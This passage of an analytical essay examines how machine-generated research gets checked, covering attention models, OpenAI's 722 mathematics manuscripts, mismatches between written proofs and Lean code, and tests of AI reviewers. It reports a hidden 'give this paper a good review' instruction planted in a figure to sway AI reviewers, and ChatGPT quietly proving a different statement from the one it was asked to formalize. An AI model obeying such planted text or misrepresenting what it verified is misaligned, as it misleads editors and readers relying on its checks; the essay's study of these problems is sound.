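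Suppose *V* is 1 and *D* is 2. If the effort of checking is 0.2, readers check papers by authors with reputations from 0.2 to 0.9. Below that range, a paper is so unlikely to be right that checking it wastes time. Above it, errors are so rare that the effort of checking would exceed the damage it prevents. If the effort is 0.5, readers check only papers by authors with reputations from 0.5 to 0.75.

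When papers become easier to write, every author writes more, but readers have a fixed amount of attention for checking them. If *c*, the value of the attention needed to check a paper, stayed the same, readers would want to check more papers than they have time for. This raises *c* until the number of papers worth checking matches the time available. The number of verified papers stays the same while the total keeps growing.

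The table follows Kuhle's own illustration in assuming that reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that authors gain as much from having a paper used as from having written it. A 63% fall in the cost of writing then raises the cost of checking from 0.2 to 0.5. The bottom row shows the limit as writing becomes free.

| Cost of checking | Reputations readers verify | Reputations readers trust | Share of papers readers verify | Share of trusted papers with errors |
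|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 | 73% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 | 29% | 12.5% |
| 0.67 | None | Above 0.67 | 0% | 17% |

Readers check a narrower range of authors, because they stop reading those with lower reputations and stop checking those with higher ones. Kuhle notes that a journal could do the same, sending only the middle group to referees while rejecting unknown authors and accepting established ones without review.

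The process can also run in reverse. For a given amount of attention, the cutoffs depend only on the effort of writing a paper divided by the time it takes to check one. If AI halves the effort of writing but cuts checking time to a quarter, that ratio doubles. In one of Kuhle's examples, readers then go from checking only papers by authors with reputations between about 0.35 and 0.82 to checking every paper. Tools for checking therefore help unknown authors only if they improve proportionally faster than tools for writing.

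Kuhle's paper contains no data of its own, and it assumes that reputations are accurate. An author who earned a good reputation through years of careful work may become less reliable after handing the work to a machine. Readers would still trust that reputation, so the errors in the last column would be more common than the table suggests.

The closest evidence Kuhle cites is an experiment by Huber and colleagues on a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior researcher. When the manuscript named only the laureate, 23% of the referees wanted to reject it, compared with 48% when it named no one and 65% when it named only the junior researcher. This shows that referees are more lenient toward a famous author, though they may have read the paper just as closely.

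### The supply of reviewers

Kuhle treats readers' attention as fixed, but peer reviewers are mostly unpaid and can decide to do less. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models how making papers easier to write could lead them to do so.

In Achim's model, an editor has limited reviewer time and can't see how good each researcher is, only the scope of each paper, such as how many experiments it reports. Researchers want a thorough review because their results count only once reviewers have established them. Broad projects suit strong researchers better than weak ones, and imitating a strong researcher by producing a broad paper would take a weak one too much work to be worthwhile. The editor can therefore use scope to tell them apart.

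AI removes much of that work. The editor can respond by demanding still broader papers, but reviewers then have more to check. Achim proves that keeping imitation as unattractive as before, without spreading scrutiny more evenly across papers, would eventually take more reviewer time than any fixed budget allows. The editor can also make imitation less rewarding by giving strong papers less scrutiny than their scientific value warrants and weak papers more. Either way, beyond some level of technology, reviewers establish less knowledge in the same amount of time, or at best the same amount.

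Reviewers in the model care about how much an hour of their time contributes to science. When that contribution falls, they offer fewer hours, which reduces verified knowledge further. If the personal burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, verified knowledge is proportional to the square of reviewer time. A 10% drop in reviewer time would then correspond to a 19% drop in verified knowledge.

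In Achim's model, the number of submissions never rises, and easier writing does damage only because editors lose a clue about quality. If editors could observe quality directly, easier writing would never reduce reviewer time or verified knowledge. Achim cites evidence that the clue is weakening. Kusumegi and colleagues found that sophisticated writing went with a better chance of publication among manuscripts written by people, but a worse chance among those written with help from language models.

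Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a separate problem that a surge in submissions would cause. They assume that authors submit to an elite journal only if the expected reward exceeds the cost. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, authors need at least a 20% chance of acceptance. If the cost halves, a 10% chance is enough, so more authors submit. The extra submissions strain the pool of reviewers and make reviews less accurate, which gives weaker papers a better chance and attracts still more of them. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation with a similar threshold, beyond which more submissions lower a journal's quality.

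The data don't yet show reviewers withdrawing. Achim reports that reviewers in a large submission system accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number accepted did not fall.

Peer review affects retractions mainly through how many flawed papers it lets through. If strained reviewers let the share of published papers with a flaw double while average readings per paper fell from 1 to 0.1, the retraction rate in the detection model would still drop to about a fifth of its earlier level.

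### Prominent results and trusted authors

In Kuhle's model, nobody checks trusted authors, whereas studies of retractions suggest that prominent work gets the most scrutiny. In Furman and colleagues' study, however, attention to a paper predicted retraction, but its author's prominence did not.

Distinguishing prominent results from trusted authors therefore removes part of the conflict. Every result matters equally in Kuhle's model, but in practice more people rely on a prominent result, so an error in it does more damage.

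Suppose a renowned team's papers are wrong 5% of the time and a lesser-known team's 20% of the time. Checking a paper by the renowned team prevents more harm only if an error in it would do more than four times as much damage. A drug trial that changes how doctors treat patients may well meet that condition, while a routine paper by the same team probably doesn't.

More papers raise the cost of checking each one, which makes this condition harder to meet. At a checking cost of 0.2, readers verify the renowned team's paper if an error would do damage of more than 4; at 0.5, the damage has to exceed 10. Prominent results may therefore get the most scrutiny when attention is plentiful or the stakes are very high, while a growing share of trusted authors' other work goes unchecked.

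Timing offers another way to reconcile the two accounts. In Kuhle's model, readers do any checking before they use a paper. They use all trusted papers unchecked, use verified papers only if they are correct, and never use ignored ones. In practice, many flaws come to light only after people have used the result. If flaws surfaced only when something went wrong in use, they would all be in unchecked papers by trusted authors. A high retraction rate for prominent work could then reflect too little checking before use, even if critics examined the papers closely afterward.

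A flaw can go unchallenged for years when people trust the paper it appears in. *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, quotes Zoé Ziani, who had doubts about a management paper when she was a doctoral student. Her adviser dismissed her concerns, finding it inconceivable to disregard work by three prominent scholars in a top journal. Gelman calls this the "research incumbency rule", meaning that once a paper is published, people act as if it were correct.

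Even heavy use of a paper won't expose an error that makes no difference to its users. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky learned in 1999–2000 that a key lemma in one of his papers was false, after Pierre Deligne had begun checking every step of his lectures. Several groups had studied and used the paper since 1993 without noticing. Voevodsky then proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, so nothing built on the original had failed.

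### Errors shared by papers from one system

A research system that writes thousands of papers may repeat the same mistake in many of them. This makes the mistake easier to find at least once. If *m* papers share a flaw, the chance that a reader exposes it in at least one of them is

1 − e^(−hnm).

If papers get a tenth of a reading each on average, a flaw that appears in only one paper has a 0.2% chance of being caught. If 500 papers share the flaw, the chance that it is caught at least once is 63%, and if 2,000 share it, 98%. Someone who knows which system wrote the flawed paper can then check that system's other papers for the same mistake. One report could lead to 2,000 retractions, twice as many as a million readings would produce if every flaw were unrelated. But if papers don't disclose which system produced them, journals may treat the first case as an isolated error.

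Shared errors can also look like confirmation. A reader who finds that three papers agree may feel no need to check any of them, even if the same model wrote all three. Using different models helps only partly. Kuhle cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard in the study, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

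Kuhle applies this to readers who stop reading papers and ask an AI what most of them conclude. Suppose 1,000 papers answer a yes-or-no question. Careful authors work independently and are right 80% of the time, while the other papers all copy the answer of one AI, which happens to be wrong. If 300 papers copy it, 560 of the remaining 700 are right, so the majority is right. If 400 copy it, only 480 papers are right and the summary repeats the AI's mistake. When careful authors are right with probability *q*, the tipping point is a copied share of

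1 − 1 ÷ (2q),

or 37.5% in this example. Papers that nobody reads can therefore still do harm, because a program that summarizes the literature counts them.

AI referees could lower the tipping point. Suppose they accept every paper that agrees with their own answer but only a share *r* of those that disagree. The tipping point becomes

1 − 1 ÷ (q(1 + r)).

In Kuhle's model, a summary of unrefereed papers repeats the AI's answer once more than 37.5% of them copy it. If referees accept only half of the papers that dissent from that answer, the threshold falls to about 17%. If they accept fewer than a quarter, the summary repeats the AI's answer even when no paper has copied it. Kuhle proposes basing summaries on preprints that no referee has filtered, but this can't help once copied papers exceed 37.5%.

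The model may exaggerate the danger from AI referees because it assumes they reject correct and incorrect dissent equally often. A referee that could follow the evidence would accept more of the correct dissenting papers. On the other hand, the model assumes that careful authors' errors are independent, but people who learned the same methods often make the same mistakes.

### Predictions about machine-generated research

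These models lead to several predictions that researchers could test.

| Prediction | Why it might hold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction rates fall as output grows | The same number of readings covers more papers | A steady rate with no improvement in checking tools |
| Flaws surface mainly when someone reuses a result | Few people read papers just to check them | Readers report most flaws before anyone builds on the papers |
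| Scrutiny follows headlines and producers' names | An error in a famous result matters more, and rivals have reason to look for it | Critics examine obscure systems' papers just as often |
| A trusted producer's routine papers go unchecked | Readers expect few errors and little damage | Critics examine routine papers as often as headline results |
| One flaw exposes many papers by the same system | The system repeats its mistakes, and checkers know where to look | Follow-up searches find no more flaws than random checks do |

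Retraction counts alone can't test the prediction about headlines, because a company might announce its most surprising results, and those might also be its least reliable. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* describes research in which findings less likely to be true were cited more, perhaps because they were more interesting. A fair test would audit headline results and routine papers from the same system in the same way, then compare the share of each group's flaws that outside readers had already reported.

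The prediction about reuse may also depend on whether a scientist or an automated system reuses the result. A scientist whose experiment fails may go back to the paper it relied on, while an automated system that takes the same result as an input may produce another wrong paper without checking the first.

### Differences from human science

The detection model includes only outside readers, but human coauthors can also reveal flaws. A student who watched a colleague invent measurements can report it even if nobody reads the paper. When one person runs a system that does all the work, there may be no such witness, so flaws in unread papers are even less likely to be found.

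Machines can leave better records, however. A system can log every command it ran and every result it discarded, including failed attempts a human author might never mention. If the producer releases complete logs and someone has time to examine them, that one person might find flaws that hundreds of ordinary readers would miss, as Carlisle did with spreadsheets of patient data.

Theories of scientific fraud also need some adjustment. A program has no career to advance, but the people and companies that decide which of its results to publish still face the rewards that tempt human authors.

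Formal proofs are an exception to the problem of scarce attention. A proof-checking program can verify every step of a proof written in a language it can read, regardless of anyone's reputation. In Kuhle's model, readers verify nearly everyone when checking takes almost no effort. But the program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to decide whether that statement matches the claim in the paper, and whether the result is new or interesting.

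Other fields can automate only part of their checking. Nee and colleagues write that in computational physics, automation works best for checking equations, units and code, and often helps with numerical accuracy. Deciding whether an approximation suits the physical problem still depends heavily on expert judgment. If automated checking makes mathematics easy to verify, people could turn their attention to questions like this, but only if they have the right expertise.

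Machine readers could undermine the assumption that the number of readings stays fixed. At less than $0.50 a paper, the checker that Bianchi and colleagues built could check ten million papers for under $5 million. If it flagged mistakes at the same rate as it did in machine-learning papers, it would produce about 47 million warnings, nearly 8 million of them false alarms. A million careful human readings would not be enough to sort them, so scientists would have to rely on the machine's ranking or ignore most of its warnings.

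Authors may also learn to satisfy automated reviewers without improving their work. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites evidence that people can game such tools, and does not make agreement with human reviewers the main goal. A tool that imitates human reviewers could also copy their tendency to be lenient with famous authors.

Ten readings by the same model are also worth less than ten by independent people. If the model overlooks a flaw because of something it never learned, running it again won't help. A checker that tends to miss the same flaws as the system that wrote the paper may add almost nothing.

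## Early records of scrutiny of machine-generated research

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased AI model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* calls this the largest public display yet of an AI system's ability in research-level mathematics. The release gives an early indication of what happens when machine-generated research arrives faster than people can read it, although mathematicians have had less than three months to respond.

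### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each family counts as one result, that amounts to about 46 days of continuous computing. A specialist who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all once.

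Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. With one main result per family, about 216 have no such proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of these could contain errors and described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative is reported as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. That is somewhat less than the 58% without a formal proof, perhaps because OpenAI counted differently or regards some results as verified by other means.

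OpenAI left much more of the checking to readers in October than it had in August, when it published ten results in a 249-page document. Each of those results had a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

On October 7, a day after their release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and in one case updating an obsolete citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people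 would find more errors. In late November, Infobae still gave the number of withdrawn manuscripts as three.

Three of 722 is 0.4%, more than three times the share of 2021 papers that journals have retracted. The two figures are hardly comparable, though, because OpenAI is both author and publisher, so nobody had to persuade an editor to act, and because all three stem from one mistake.

It isn't clear who found the error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. An internal audit seems more plausible, because an outsider would have had to find one wrong sign among 722 manuscripts in a day. The 14 revisions announced at the same time also look like in-house work. If OpenAI found the error, the withdrawals are little evidence of how closely anyone else was reading.

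The withdrawals also give only limited support to the prediction that one flaw will call many papers by the same system into question. Three manuscripts were withdrawn together because two built on the first, which can also happen in human mathematics.

### What outside readers examined

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his specialty. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Formal proofs therefore seem scarcer in his field than in the release as a whole. Buzzard chose manuscripts by subject, which suggests that scrutiny depends on what readers know as well as on how famous a result is.

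Other mathematicians struggled to get that far. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. It seems that mathematicians read the texts because they came from OpenAI and would not have read them from an unknown author. That fits Kuhle's model, in which readers ignore authors whose reputations are too low to justify the effort of checking.

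A reader who gives up on a badly written proof won't find its errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it out.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the published families may represent fewer than one in ten of them.

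The failures matter because a model that attempts thousands of problems has thousands of chances to produce a convincing false proof. If it did so for 2% of the problems it couldn't solve, and OpenAI published everything that looked solved, about 74 of the 372 main results would be false. None of those 74 could have a valid formal proof, so they would make up about a third of the 216 results without one. The true share could be far lower if OpenAI's own checks caught most of the false proofs.

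The number of people willing to read the manuscripts may also change. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has 752 members, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and objected to the company releasing over 700 files at once, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. Anyone who follows that advice may be less inclined to check the manuscripts. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. If these pay specialists to check particular proofs, the company will partly decide which results get scrutiny.

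### What a formal proof checks

If the statement checked in Lean matches the claim made in words, a reader can trust the claim without following the argument. Producing the formal proof can also be relatively quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which the company announced in September, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

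The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI answered that a solution can break down in a finite time, and published a written proof along with Lean code that it said formalized the results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match.

They explain the difficulty with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as

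(x − 1)(x + 1)².

At x = 0 this equals −1, whereas the original expression equals 1. They asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean code. It used the correct factors instead,

(x − 1)²(x + 1),

and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

The Navier–Stokes paper has a similar mismatch with its Lean code, although Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's written proof is wrong. One lemma controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. For a bound involving pressure, the code proves a different inequality by a different argument. A mathematician who used either result from the paper would be relying on a claim that the cited code doesn't prove.

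The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the main result. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical language faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect general method, but people and programs can still compare a particular paper with its code, as the three researchers did.

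A formal proof also can't show that its authors gave proper credit. All ten of the August results had formal proofs, but specialists still objected to how OpenAI had presented one of them. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two earlier papers showed people had not been stuck on the problem. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity.

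### Attention to famous problems

Of the results discussed here, the Navier–Stokes proof has had the most detailed outside examination. Within a month of the announcement, Hansen's team had compared several of the paper's estimates with the Lean code and posted the mismatches. Journalists gathered comments on the October manuscripts, mostly about their readability, their relevance and how OpenAI released them.

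This fits the prediction that results in the headlines get more scrutiny, but other differences between the two releases could also explain it. Readers had a month to examine the Navier–Stokes proof before the 722 manuscripts appeared. The proof was a single argument with public code that people could compare with the text. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denied. Such a dispute gives people a reason to look closely at a result, whether or not it is famous.

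The boldest claims in the October release include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can approximately solve, and a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Both problems are famous, but the mathematical community had not confirmed either result when International Business Times described them. According to Free Press Journal, a person edited the Riemann manuscript for readability, which suggests that OpenAI's staff took extra care with it. Clearer writing could help readers find errors in a prominent result that they would miss in a routine one that is hard to read.

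The title of one withdrawn manuscript also refers to a prominent subject, the algebraicity of Weil classes. This is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another problem with a million-dollar prize. If OpenAI checked its most ambitious claims first, the withdrawals may reflect where it looked rather than where the errors were.

On October 26, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. The committee may be very thorough, but nobody else can find a flaw in the proof until it is released, so a lack of public criticism is not evidence of its quality.

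### Results that specialists read closely

In a few small tests, specialists looked at every result. OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that tests whether AI can produce checkable, research-level proofs. The problems' authors had already solved them, so they were well placed to spot a wrong proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts judged one attempt incorrect, although OpenAI had been confident about it, and were still reviewing several others.

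In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions read the agents' papers closely and rejected both.

Two rejections out of two are statistically compatible with a true rejection rate as low as 16%. A rejection also doesn't imply a flaw that would require a retraction, since a correct paper can be too weak to publish. Still, the original researchers had spent a long time on the same questions and could judge choices that other readers might have accepted. Very few of the 722 manuscripts are likely to get such well-prepared readers.

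These tests also differ from the October release in how the work was selected. OpenAI published its attempts at all ten First Proof problems, including the failures. In October, it published only results it considered significant. Critics could therefore find a lower share of errors in the October manuscripts even if the model were no more reliable.

### Disputes over credit

Several early challenges to AI discoveries concerned who deserved credit. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, immediately objected that the model had only found existing solutions that he himself hadn't known about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

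In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen soon disputed the credit, saying it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The dispute casts doubt on how much Claude contributed, but not on Anthropic's account of how the enzymes work.

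Credit disputes may surface quickly because someone has a direct interest in raising them. Scientists who have spent years on a problem will notice when a company announces that its model has solved it. No one has a similar interest in finding a wrong lemma, which may harm nobody until another researcher relies on it. The early record could therefore contain many complaints about credit and few about wrong results, even if wrong results are more common.

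### What exposes AI-written papers

Journals have also retracted papers with signs of AI use in the text. Some contain chatbot phrases, such as "as an AI language model", which anyone can find with a search engine. Retraction Watch keeps a list of papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing.

Invented references are another common sign. In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its two editors and its deputy editor. Retraction Watch reported that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references listed articles that didn't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the editorial on November 12, after the authors' explanations did not resolve its concerns. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* also retracted a high school student's paper on AI in the pharmaceutical industry. The journal's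 investigation found that the student had used generative AI to identify and understand sources and had not checked the references.

But references can be wrong for other reasons. Sweden's national board for research misconduct dismissed a case against a professor whose book allegedly contained references invented by AI. She denied fabricating references and said she had made ordinary editing mistakes.

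Detecting that a machine wrote a paper is different from detecting that its results are wrong. Suppose AI has written 1,000 papers, of which 5% contain an obvious trace of a chatbot and 20% have a wrong result. If the two are unrelated, a search for traces finds 50 papers, including only ten with a wrong result, and misses the other 190 that have one. Careless authors may be more likely both to leave traces and to make errors, which would make the search somewhat more useful. But authors can remove the traces in a few minutes without correcting anything else.

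The journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* retracted a paper after readers questioned its results and its sole author refused to share the data. The paper described a survey on using AI at work, and the American Psychological Association and *Time* had publicized it. Sandra Grinschgl of the University of Bern noticed that the bars in one chart didn't match their labels, and she and two colleagues raised further concerns. Her check of the chart would have worked equally well whether or not AI helped write the paper.

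None of these problems was discovered because someone tried to build on a result and failed. This is weak evidence against the prediction that most flaws will surface through reuse, because reuse takes time and many of these papers were opinion pieces or surveys that few people would build on. Laboratories might not find wrong results in AI-written experimental papers until years later.

### Tests of machine readers

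Machines may be able to review the papers that people can't get to. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested this by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. He drew up a list of 62 types of error, from statistical mistakes to unjustified claims about causes. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made them subtler. He altered some passages and deleted others, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

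Litvak then gave the papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial reviewing tools. Another language model judged whether their comments matched the planted errors.

| System | Errors caught out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
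| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |
| All systems together | 93 | Not given | Not given |

Using several systems helped, but when Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, the repeat runs found no additional errors.

Different systems also miss some of the same errors. Together, the 11 versions and tools missed seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions. If each had missed errors independently at its own rate, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would be about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. In one case, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without it, a careful reviewer would ask whether they had run several analyses and published only the most favorable.

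Omissions are hard to detect because the reader has to know what should have been there. They matter a great deal in machine-generated research because a system can try thousands of approaches and report only one.

GPT-5.5 made an average of 51 comments per paper, only about seven of which matched planted errors. The test doesn't show how many of the others were wrong, and some may have identified real problems in the original papers. If a person needed five minutes to assess each comment, one paper would take more than four hours. At the same rates per paper, checking the 722 mathematics manuscripts would cost about $217 and produce nearly 37,000 comments.

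Litvak cautions that he only spot-checked the planted errors and that they may not resemble real ones. Psychology papers also differ from mathematical proofs. But he cites a study in which Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best setup caught 71.6% of them. The similar figure suggests that his result isn't peculiar to psychology, though both studies used artificial errors.

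Mathematicians have already used ChatGPT to check OpenAI's results. Lee asked it about one of the high-profile October manuscripts and got the reply that the result was "a serious hallucination". She doesn't establish in her essay whether this was correct, and a specialist would still have to check either the proof or the criticism. Bastounis and colleagues got a more useful answer because they directed ChatGPT to a particular lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper. In under four minutes, it found the places in the paper and the code where the number of derivatives differed, which the researchers could verify themselves.

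Authors can also try to manipulate AI reviewers. The sleuth Nick Brown found a preprint with an instruction telling them to give the paper a good review, which the authors had hidden in a figure in tiny letters the same color as the graph. The instruction also appeared in the version in a biomedical engineering journal, whose publisher later retracted the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. An ordinary reader would almost certainly have missed it, but Brown had been searching for such prompts.

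### Shared records of checking

Much of the checking people do leaves no public record. A mathematician may confirm a lemma, or a programmer may run a paper's code, without telling anyone. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a shared record of such work. Each entry would identify the claim, the version of the paper, what the reader checked and what evidence they found. Readers would give their judgment before seeing anyone else's, so that an early opinion wouldn't sway the rest.

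The record would show the depth of each check on a scale from 0 to 7. A note that a paper is relevant would count as level 0, a check of one step in a proof as level 2, an independent replication as level 6 and successful use of the result as level 7. Buzzard's search for relevant manuscripts would rank near the bottom, while Hansen's team could record a check of specific lemmas. Readers could then distinguish dozens of brief endorsements from one detailed audit.

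Zong and Zhang also want to direct people to papers that others have neglected. They suggest that the priority of a check should be proportional to

(fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) ÷ expected cost.

"Fit" is the checker's competence for the task, and "marginal gain" is what a check of a given depth would add. Suppose an error in a famous theorem would matter ten times as much as one in a routine theorem, but the routine theorem scores ten times as high for neglectedness. All else being equal, the two have the same priority, but readers who follow the headlines would all check the famous one.

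The formula is only a starting point, since nobody has yet measured its terms or shown that using it would reveal more flaws than readers find on their own. Zong and Zhang acknowledge that people could flood the system with worthless papers, and that even the label "unverified" might make those papers seem somewhat legitimate. Busy scientists would also have to make time to record what they had checked.

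Even a partial record of checks could tell us things that retractions can't, because it would include checks that found nothing wrong. OpenAI's repository keeps old versions of its manuscripts and a history of corrections and withdrawals. But for most of the 719 manuscripts still in it, readers can't tell from that history whether a specialist has worked through the proof or no one has opened the file.
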